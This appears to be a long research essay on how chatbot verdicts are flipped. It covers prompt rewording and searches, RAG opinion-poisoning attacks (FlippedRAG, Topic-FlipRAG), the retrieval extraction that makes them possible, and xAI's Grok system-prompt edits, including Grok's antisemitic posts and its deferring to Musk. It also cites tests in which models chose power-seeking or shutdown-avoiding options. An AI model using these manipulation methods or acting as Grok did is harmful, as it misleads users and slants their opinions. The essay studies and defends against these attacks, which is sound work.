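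Rewording flips some verdicts more easily than others because some dilemmas are close calls. The researchers ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and measured how much the verdicts varied. Posts that split a model's verdicts roughly 65 to 35 had a fitted flip rate about twice that of posts where a different verdict came up about once in 65 runs. The abstract and the results section give different correlations between this variation and the flip rate (0.37 to 0.71 and 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model), but all are positive. Posts where no one was judged at fault were among the easiest to flip. The paper gives inconsistent flip rates for that verdict, 30.2 and 54.0 percent, but both are far above the 8.9 percent for verdicts that blamed the other party.

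Huang fitted a formula that shows why close calls are easier to flip. Let $\theta$ be the model's stance on an act, from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favor), as measured with rating scales. Under two opposite wordings, the probability that the model endorses the act is

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is how far the wording shifts the stance and $s$ is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance does. With $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, a model with no stance endorses the act 88 percent of the time under one wording and 12 percent under the other. If its stance is 0.8, it endorses the act more than 99 percent of the time under both. A close call doesn't guarantee a flip, however. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, but switching the question between "approve" and "oppose" barely affected it.

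The model's reasoning might also show which verdicts are easy to change. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried three kinds of persuasion on each of 40 answers. Answers whose reasoning had switched between ethical frameworks, for example from duties to consequences, flipped in 88.3 percent of attempts, compared with 68.3 percent for answers whose reasoning stayed within one framework. The sample is small, and the flips include answers that the model modified but did not reverse.

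When chances are this unequal, a search gets its easy successes early and then slows down. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyzes the same effect in repeated attempts at test problems and jailbreaks. More attempts quickly bring success on any single problem close to certain, but the average over many problems improves far more slowly because it comes to depend on those with a tiny chance of success per attempt. The last column of the table shows this slowdown, with only 17 percentage points gained from 10 to 50 tries.

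An operator can save money by running the original question a few dozen times before starting a search. If the target verdict never appears, the dilemma is probably a poor candidate, and an operator who only needs an example of the model taking a certain side can pick another dilemma. If the target verdict appears often, a search may be unnecessary. When a model gives the target verdict 35 percent of the time, ten runs of the unchanged question have about a 99 percent chance of producing it at least once, which is enough for a screenshot. A search is only worthwhile for an operator who needs a wording that reliably produces the verdict when other people try it.

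### How good the best wording gets

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of replies to it that show a given behavior. They examine how high the largest of these probabilities gets as the number of prompts grows. They wanted to help developers predict rare failures, but the same calculation applies to an operator who samples wordings at random and keeps the best.

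If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, they find that for large $n$ it approximately follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

with constants $C$ and $c$ that depend on the model, the behavior and the source of the prompts. Suppose the best of 100 wordings yields the target verdict 10 percent of the time and the best of 1,000 yields it 20 percent of the time. Each tenfold increase then multiplies $-\log Q$ by about 0.7, so the forecast is 32 percent for 10,000 wordings and 46 percent for 100,000. The best wording keeps improving, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before.

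One test by Jones and colleagues resembles a search for a verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts that described assistants with different jobs and personalities. Under each prompt, the model answered two-option questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The prompts didn't ask for either option. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the bad option among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. When no prompt in the small sample had made the bad option the more likely one, the average error was 0.14, which could easily change whether a search looks worthwhile.

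These forecasts apply to random sampling from a fixed source. An optimizer that learns from earlier tries could improve faster, and a better source of wordings would change the constants. The forecasts also rely on the ten highest probabilities in the small sample, so the winner's curse will distort them if an operator measures each wording with only a few replies.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how much selecting arguments increases their effect. Seven models answered multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Ten-sentence arguments that each model had written itself flipped 50.2 percent of the answers on average. The researchers then chose, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models, regardless of which model wrote it, and the average rose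 to 61.5 percent.

The gain was 23.6 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B but 2.4 for GPT-5.1, which is within the margin of error. An operator would choose the arguments that worked best on one particular model and would probably gain more. An argument for one side is very different from a neutral wording, and most of the questions tested knowledge rather than moral judgment. Still, moral disputes had the highest flip rate of the exam's 57 subjects, at 80.8 percent, and elementary mathematics had the lowest, at 20.9 percent.

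### Reasoning models and newer models

The evidence on whether reasoning before answering makes moral verdicts harder to flip is mixed. In the Reddit study, four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, had an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent on the 1,200 posts from the format test, close to the rates of ordinary models when the answer format changed. When a model rechecked its conclusion, that was a sign that the case was close. Verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time when a model rechecked itself in all three formats, compared with 76.2 percent when it never did.

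In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, asking models to reason step by step made them easier to sway. The share of moral answers that flipped rose from about 37 to 51 percent in both directions, and GPT-4o's rate under misleading pressure rose from 13 to 34 percent. In most of the moral cases the researchers examined, the model's reasoning had incorporated the claim about experts or the majority. Telling models to judge independently of outside consensus cut the flip rate to about 17 percent. These were mostly older models told to reason, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason.

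Reasoning helps more when the difficulty lies in the form of the question. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57 percent less sensitive to Elkins and Chun's reworded proposals than the version without reasoning. Huang, whose tests include the newest models in any of these studies, found that reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no bias. It also cut GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming the question from 0.42 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference. At maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5's biases were all small. But models often do no reasoning at a low reasoning setting, and Sonnet 5 did none in 99.1 percent of requests.

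Newer models weren't consistently more stable. Among the models Huang tested, Luna had the strongest bias toward affirming the question, and Opus 5 without reasoning had several biases. Letting the model answer in its own words avoided the problem. In 97.5 percent of such replies, two judge models both found a clear decision, and the stances they recorded closely matched the ratings. So an operator whose wording only works with forced yes-or-no answers would probably lose the effect when users asked the question in an ordinary chat.

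Training can make a model's verdicts depend less on the order of the options while barely changing how much they depend on who tells the story. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6 percent of cases when the options switched places, down from 14.3 percent before training. But when given each side of a conflict separately, it still sided with the narrator in 44.0 percent of cases, down from 45.3 percent. A prompt search on models like this one is therefore likely to flip more verdicts by retelling the story from another point of view than by reordering the options.

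## Optimized documents that turn a search-based chatbot's answer for or against

In the searches described so far, the operator changes the words that a user or company sends to the model. Many chatbots also look up documents before they answer and add passages from them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Outsiders wrote most of those passages, so an operator who controls neither the question nor the system prompt can still add text to the prompt, for example by editing an encyclopedia article or publishing a web page.

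A group at Wuhan University turned this into an automated search for a stance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it. In all three papers, the target is an answer that argues for or against something, such as legal abortion. The optimizer scores how relevant a document looks to the question, which is only a proxy for the stance, and never scores the answer itself.

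### How the search works

A RAG system's retriever converts the question and every document into embeddings. It ranks the documents by the dot product $E(q)\cdot E(d)$, which is large when two texts have similar content. The language model then receives the question and the top few documents. These papers used the top three, so an operator whose documents fill all three places controls all the retrieved evidence.

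The operator can't see inside the retriever, so they first build a substitute for it. They ask the chatbot many ordinary questions and tell it to copy out the passages it received, which shows what the retriever treats as relevant. They then train a small open ranking model to rank those passages above others. In the FlippedRAG experiments, the substitute's top ten results overlapped with the real retriever's by 57 to 63 percent.

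The operator has white-box access to the substitute and can use its gradients. They pick documents that already hold the target stance and search for a short string $t$ to put at the start of each document $d$. For a question $q$, the string maximizes

$$R(q,t) + \lambda_1 \log P(t) + \lambda_2 F(d,t)$$

$R$ is the relevance according to the substitute, $P$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the string, and $F$ measures how naturally the string fits with the document. The last two terms keep the string from looking like gibberish.

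FlippedRAG fits each string to one question, while Topic-FlipRAG tries to cover the many questions people might ask about a topic. A language model lists points that these questions have in common and works them into the document, within a limit on how much of the text it may change. A gradient search then adds a string that raises the document's average relevance to the questions. In one test, the two steps together raised the share of the top three places held by documents with the target stance from 43 to 70 percent. The edits alone raised it to 51 percent and the string alone to 59 percent.

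### How far the answers moved

Chen and colleagues' FlippedRAG study took its questions from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against controversial proposals. The ProCon.org data cover more than 80 topics, with about 30 passages each. The study used 30 of these topics, a collection of about 500,000 documents, and three models (Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Vicuna 13B). The researchers altered three to ten documents per question. A larger model then classified each answer as against (0), neutral (1) or for (2).

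The attack succeeded on 30 to 57 percent of the questions, depending on the model, the retriever and the direction. Any move toward the target counted as a success, including one from "against" to "neutral". The average shift over all combinations was 0.43 points. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, since 7 to 10 percent of answers changed when the researchers ran the unaltered system twice. Each success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points because there were only 30 questions.

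Topic-FlipRAG moved answers by an average of 0.49 points with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. This measure counts movement in either direction, and the unaltered system's answers already differed by 0.24 points from run to run. Subtracting that leaves a rough estimate of 0.25 points, though some of this movement may have been away from the target.

The table shows the shifts by topic area. The FlippedRAG figures are averages over its three models, and the Topic-FlipRAG figures are averages over both models and both directions, minus the normal variation.

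| Topic area | 2024 study, Qwen1.5 14B | 2024 study, Llama 3 8B | FlippedRAG, target "for" | FlippedRAG, target "against" | Topic-FlipRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Education | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Society | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Health | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

In the 2024 study, answers to government questions shifted least, and on one model they shifted the wrong way. Chen and colleagues suggested that the models might have had special training on such topics. But in the FlippedRAG study, answers to government questions shifted most. Both results are probably due largely to chance, because the samples were small. The 2024 values are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen answers per area, and FlippedRAG's percentages imply 6 to 13 questions per area. Topic-FlipRAG used many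 more questions and found smaller differences between areas, so there is little reason to think that answers in any area are especially easy to shift.

PoisonedRAG, an earlier and much cruder attack, did about as well. It has a model write a one-sided text and puts the user's question at the top. It succeeded on 57 percent of questions when the target was "for" and 67 percent when it was "against". In the same setup, FlippedRAG succeeded on 53 percent when the target was "against". When the target was "for", the FlippedRAG paper reports both 53 and 63 percent. The gradient search therefore does little to raise the success rate, but it produces documents that are harder to filter out.

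*Confundo* (2026), which presents a competing attack, reports that neither FlippedRAG nor Topic-FlipRAG could get strongly negative answers to ProCon questions. But it scored the answers' sentiment, and a calm argument against a proposal may not sound negative. The competing attack also had an advantage on this measure because its developers had trained it with a sentiment score.

### Effects on readers

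In the FlippedRAG user study, 54 people asked a RAG system about three topics and then rated their own opinions from 1 (against) to 7 (for). Half used the unaltered system and half used one with optimized documents. The last column of the table shows the difference between the groups divided by their pooled standard deviation.

| Topic | Target | Unaltered system | Altered system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
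| Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 | 0.58 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 | 0.73 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 | 1.16 |

The average difference is 1.2 points, or a fifth of the scale. All three differences are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the first has a p-value of about 0.04 and would not be significant after correcting for testing three topics. The researchers also didn't record opinions beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. The Topic-FlipRAG study had the same design and size and found differences of 16 and 17 percent of the scale on vegetarianism and space colonization.

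A later study from the group, *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), did measure opinions before and after. It recruited 81 students and used Joe Biden and LeBron James as topics. About 52 percent of those who used the altered system moved toward the target, and the average shift was about 23 percent of the scale. Opinions in the control group stayed roughly stable.

A third group in that study had to judge whether someone had manipulated the answers. The researchers describe the attack as well hidden because only 22 percent identified Biden as the target and 7 percent identified James. But another 52 percent in the Biden case and 41 percent in the James case suspected manipulation aimed at something else. Most people who saw the Biden answers therefore suspected manipulation of some kind.

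### Defenses

FlippedRAG tested several ways to detect or weaken its attack. A spam filter set to flag 7 percent of normal documents caught 25 percent of FlippedRAG's documents and 98 percent of PoisonedRAG's. A check for improbable text couldn't separate FlippedRAG's documents from normal ones. Hiding random words from the retriever helped only when it hid more than half of them, which would also damage ordinary searches.

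Two other defenses worked somewhat better. Having a model rephrase the user's question before retrieval cut the attack's success rate from 63 to 40 percent. With RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the keywords, the rate was 40 percent for attacks toward "for" and 47 percent for attacks toward "against". In its original tests, RobustRAG had held the success rate of attacks on factual questions to about 5 percent. A false answer to a factual question usually depends on one wrong detail, which correct details from other documents can outnumber, but an opinion can affect many of the words in a document.

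A company can also try to stop the first step by blocking requests to copy out the retrieved passages. GPT-4 caught 90 percent of the original requests and a commercial filter caught all of them, but a reworded request got past both most of the time.

A newer retriever may help more. In the DiscourseFlip experiments, documents made with Topic-FlipRAG reached the model for 20 to 24 percent of questions with one retriever but about 1 percent with a newer one from the Qwen family. FlippedRAG still succeeded on 30 to 40 percent of questions against a Qwen retriever in its own tests, probably because it had several documents for each question. The DiscourseFlip comparison spread ten documents over about 146 questions per topic.

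DiscourseFlip gets around a different defense, telling the model to stay neutral on the main topic, by using documents about neighboring subjects, such as Microsoft's share price when the target is an opinion about an AI bubble. With that instruction in place, the attack still worked on about 60 percent of the questions it had affected without it. According to the paper's references, though, the tested models had been modified to remove their refusals, so an ordinary chatbot might be harder to influence.

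### Changed evidence and changed wording

A model is inconsistent if its verdict changes when an operator rewords a question without changing its meaning, because the evidence is the same. If the operator changes the documents instead, a different verdict may be reasonable. A careful person who read three articles in favor of a policy and none against it might also write a favorable summary. The model can be completely faithful to its sources and still give a skewed answer because of what the retriever selected.

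In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that documents can turn a search-based chatbot's answer without being written by an optimizer. To the collection being searched, they added documents that made true claims on only one side of 42 controversial topics. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and found that the supplied sources supported the claims in all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered 210 questions, using the five top-ranked documents for each. On a scale from −1 (all answers against) to 1 (all in favor), its average stance was 0.04 with the original collection, 0.37 when the added documents were in favor, and −0.33 when they were against. On average, fewer than two of the five documents came from the added set.

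Four other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, also shifted their answers in the intended direction. All of them were told to use only the retrieved documents, which probably made them depend on those documents more than a chatbot that can also draw on its training would.

The researchers then compared two remedies. Telling Opus 4.8 to weigh both sides equally moved the averages only to 0.26 and −0.29, because the instruction couldn't supply the missing arguments. Giving it two documents in favor, two against and one neutral, without that instruction, brought them to 0.15 and 0.04. With both remedies, both averages were 0.02.

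The usual check for a slanted question is to rephrase it and see whether the verdict holds. Optimized documents can defeat this check too. FlippedRAG had a 40 percent success rate on rephrased questions, and Topic-FlipRAG is designed to work across different wordings. A consistent verdict could even make a manipulated answer look more trustworthy. The reader has to examine the sources and ask what is missing from them to find the problem.

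Rephrasing a question also changes which documents a retriever finds, so a flip in a RAG system may come from new evidence, from the model's sensitivity to wording, or from both. Keeping the documents fixed while changing the question would separate the two causes. An operator can also hide instructions in a document that tell the model which side to take, and a model that follows them is no longer summarizing evidence. In the FlippedRAG comparison, hidden instructions succeeded on 27 percent of questions when the target answer was "for" and 50 percent when it was "against".

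### Deployed search assistants

The Wuhan group ran its attacks on systems it built from open models. Its only reported test on a commercial product was a pilot in which ChatGPT, with web search on, copied passages from the pages it found. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether optimized documents can change a deployed assistant's stance on a political or moral question.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but planted material on other topics mostly did not appear. The invented concept had no competing documents, so it was a much easier case than a contested question such as abortion, which has thousands.

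Once optimized documents reach the chatbot, their slant would probably carry over into its answer. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacks support in the cited sources. The rest are supported, so a one-sided set of sources would usually produce a one-sided summary.

Marketing firms in China already sell a manual version of this search. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily, describes firms that publish promotional articles where chatbots are likely to find them. Some operators invented reviews and medical experts, and one chatbot's list of recommendations included a smart wristband that didn't exist. The firms ask a chatbot about the client's type of product before and after publishing, and treat the job as basically done when the brand appears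 with the intended description. They also check whether it keeps appearing when they rephrase the question.

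## Grok's system prompt revisions in 2025

A company that runs its own chatbot can change the answers by rewriting the system prompt. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. Several times, Musk publicly complained about one of Grok's answers and promised a fix, and xAI then edited the prompt. People made these revisions, and nobody has reported that xAI used an automated optimizer. But the loop is the same as in an automated search, with Musk's complaints in place of a scorer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that it was unclear at the time how far Musk directed the edits himself.

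### The May incident

In February 2025, users discovered that an update to the system prompt had stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

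The edit explicitly told Grok to take a position, and it was easy to notice because a line about one topic changed Grok's answers about many others.

### The July revisions

In June, Grok told a user that violence from right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, a claim multiple studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*).

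Grok's prompt already included a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream media. On the evening of July 6, xAI published stronger instructions, telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI also told Grok not to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly.

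In another case that summer, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning. WBUR (2025) reports that Grok's new answer to the same question was "low fertility rates", which matched Musk's position. With only one answer from before and one from after, the change could be ordinary variation between runs, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce the concern that Musk often raises.

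The most extreme outputs came on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. In an apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

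To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three lines of the system prompt. The first included the phrase "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

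xAI made more changes within a week. It removed permission to make politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt and released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. On July 11, it told Grok to act more independently and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 15, it restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect claims, according to The Decoder. Grok 4's prompt had contained a similar permission on July 11, so xAI was apparently using different prompts for different versions of Grok at the same time.

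### The New York Times replay test

Thompson, Mondría Terol and colleagues measured the effect of these edits in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, September 2025). They used Grok's API, which gives other programs access to the model, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They put xAI's old system prompts in front of the questions to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot. The analysis covered thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

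By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData. The trend since May was uneven. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes an update just after the MechaHitler posts that moved the answers sharply to the left, which xAI reversed within days.

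These counts are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, 35 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 31 percent of the time. If the remaining six answers had also moved right, making the split 27 to 14, the figure would still be about 6 percent. The difference between topics is stronger evidence, because random changes would be unlikely to move economic answers mostly one way and social answers mostly the other.

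When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May 16 prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that data suggested the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

The reporters also asked the same questions of a business version called "Unprompted Grok", which runs without the public chatbot's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is good evidence that the prompts mattered, but it can't show that xAI intended every shift, and the leftward shifts don't fit what Musk had asked for.

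### What the replay can separate

The main strength of the design is that only the system prompt changes while the model stays fixed, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. Comparing old posts on X would mix the effects of prompts with those of new models, different users and different news.

But replaying prompts on a fixed model can't measure the effect of a new model. Grok 4 arrived between the July 6 and July 11 prompts, so if a test switches models at that point, any difference could come from the new prompt or the new model. For example, Grok answered on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. To separate the causes, a tester would run both prompts on both models, then compare prompts on the same model to measure the effect of the edit and compare models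 under the same prompt to measure the effect of the update.

New training data could also have contributed. On June 21, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use to train Grok. PolitiFact reported that the replies included false claims, such as that secondhand smoke exposure isn't real. A model trained on such material could move to the right without any edit to its prompt.

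A replay also requires the prompts that were actually in use. xAI blamed three prompt lines for the July 8 posts, including one about offending politically correct people. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line doesn't appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. A replay of the published July prompts would therefore have omitted that instruction.

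Even the version without a prompt may have had instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that by November 2025, xAI's public collection included text that the company inserts before requests sent through the API. If xAI was already using such text during the Times test, the reporters were adding old prompts to existing instructions.

Standardized questions also leave out the setting in which people saw many of Grok's answers. On X, Grok read the surrounding thread, and xAI said that the July 8 instructions made it follow the tone of earlier posts. A survey question sent on its own has no earlier posts to follow. The violence question may show a similar gap between testing and live use, since the live chatbot took a side in June while the replayed May 16 version declined to. However, the two questions may have been worded differently,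 and a claim about deaths differs from one about the number of incidents.

Outsiders can no longer run the better version of the test on the original models. xAI announced that it would retire Grok 3 and the July 2025 version of Grok 4 from its API on May 15, 2026 (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

### Side effects of a broad instruction

Musk complained about particular answers, but the lines xAI added in July applied to every question. An instruction to distrust the media can change an answer about abortion as easily as one about political violence, and its wording doesn't determine whether the answer moves left or right. The Times reporters saw Grok's leftward shift on social issues as a sign that Musk's control was limited. By heise's account, the edits made Grok's politics less uniform across topics.

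The July 8 posts show how several instructions can combine. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless when the post is friendly, but it favors a hateful reply in a hateful thread, and Grok's prompt also included an instruction not to worry about giving offense. xAI said that because of these instructions, Grok ignored its core values in order to be engaging and reinforced any leanings users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

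It is still uncertain which lines did the most harm. The Decoder links the posts to the July 6 instruction to be politically incorrect, and Willison at first suspected the same published lines. xAI instead blamed the old instructions, based on its ablations. Because the old and new lines were live at the same time, outsiders couldn't separate their effects, and xAI had an interest in blaming a coding error rather than a deliberate edit.

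Some of the offensive behavior also predates the published edit. In the two days before xAI posted the July 6 lines, Grok repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood. It also blamed cuts by Musk and Trump for contributing to deaths in the Texas floods, an answer Musk presumably didn't want. Either xAI had already made unpublished changes, or Grok could write such replies without the new lines.

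The developer Ian Bicking objected that a prompt edit alone was too simple an explanation, because similar edits don't push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison answered that even if the prompt caused the behavior, a model that a prompt can push that far must have weaker safeguards. In that case, the side effects of a broad instruction depend on both the model and the wording, and an operator can't assume that an instruction tested on one model is safe on another.

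Grok 4 soon showed a slant that was not written into its prompt. When users asked for its view on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. It did this, for example, when asked to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), asking "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" support produced a longer answer with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against.

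xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, but knew it was xAI's product and looked for what the company or Musk had said. A comment in the prompt promised that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Meanwhile, xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison also found a separate new instruction that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It was a response to searches in which Grok had picked up the MechaHitler meme and given it as its surname.

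xAI was using new instructions to contain behavior that came partly from the model and partly from what it found online. An automated search would have the same problem if it scored only the answers someone had complained about. To catch side effects, it would also have to score responses to unrelated questions, hostile threads and questions that lead the model to search the web.

Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok 3 promoted fringe climate views in a way that earlier versions hadn't. This shift is left off the list of prompt revisions because the comparison is between different models, and the prompt may not have caused it. When a reporter asked Grok about the shift, it described steps that xAI had taken to make it politically neutral, but a chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence.

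### Disclosure of system prompts

The Times reporters could run their test only because xAI had begun publishing its prompts in May. Researchers also used the published prompts in the 2025 study *Don't Change My View*. They rewrote Grok 4's prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview and checked whether a statistical test could detect the change from Grok's answers.

The missing July line shows that publication was less reliable than it looked. xAI updated its collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing every prompt automatically when it goes live. An xAI engineer had earlier written that the company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it told Grok to do. But users can extract a prompt only if they ask while it is in use, and they can't be sure that the text they get is complete or genuine.

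In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI and Anthropic as publishing system prompts for their leading chatbots and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks xAI's collection, listed the last change as six months earlier and marked the project as inactive.

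Under Measure 7.1 of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must describe in a "Model Report" how they intend a model to operate, including its system prompt. The measure doesn't by itself require them to give users a copy of the prompt. A prompt recorded when a model is released would also be of little use for investigating a line that was in the prompt for only 16 hours.

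Publishing system prompts wouldn't reveal every editorial decision. Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), so Grokipedia's slant can enter other chatbots' answers through the documents they retrieve. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes a halt in the encyclopedia's review process that xAI never announced.

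### Grok in 2026

Later versions of Grok take political positions more readily, but outsiders know less about why. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers, both to the first question and to the first message pressing it for one. Grok 4.3 gave 34 percent of strongly liberal users a position in response to the first question, and it also gave conservatives a position more often than Grok 3 had. The audit can't determine whether xAI intended this change or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

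A study of the 2026 US midterm elections found a much stronger slant. The research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. The question ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

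This was a forced choice through the API. The consumer apps refused to answer the question, but the researchers got similar recommendations from them by making simple changes to the prompt. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people normally see in ChatGPT.

The researchers then turned off web search for 30 of the races. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, picked the Republican in one, and refused in five. Grok refused 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three races. Its preference for Republicans therefore depended on its searches, as Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) explains. With search on, Grok had cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and posts on X in 41 percent.

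A system prompt could produce this pattern without mentioning a party, for example by telling the model where to search or which sources to distrust. The researchers noticed that one request to Grok's API contained about 1,240 extra tokens that they could not see or remove. Those tokens may be political instructions, but they could just as well be descriptions of Grok's search tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 also appeared to receive hidden text through its API in 2025, but Willison could confirm only that it included the current date.

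## Researchers who choose the prompt after seeing the result

xAI rewrote Grok's prompt after seeing answers that Elon Musk disliked. Researchers who use language models to produce data can do the same when a result disappoints them, and readers of the finished paper usually can't tell. The practice resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher analyzes the same data in many ways and reports only an analysis that gives a p-value below 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, and it loses this meaning once the researcher has chosen the analysis for its result.

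### The choices a prompt adds

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Conservative Party manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. This requires labeling thousands of sentences as left-wing or right-wing, which a language model can do quickly. The researcher has to choose a model, the wording of the instructions, any examples to include, a temperature and a rule for turning replies into labels. Unlike ordinary p-hacking, which changes only the analysis of the same data, changing the prompt produces new data, and the researcher can still p-hack the analysis afterward.

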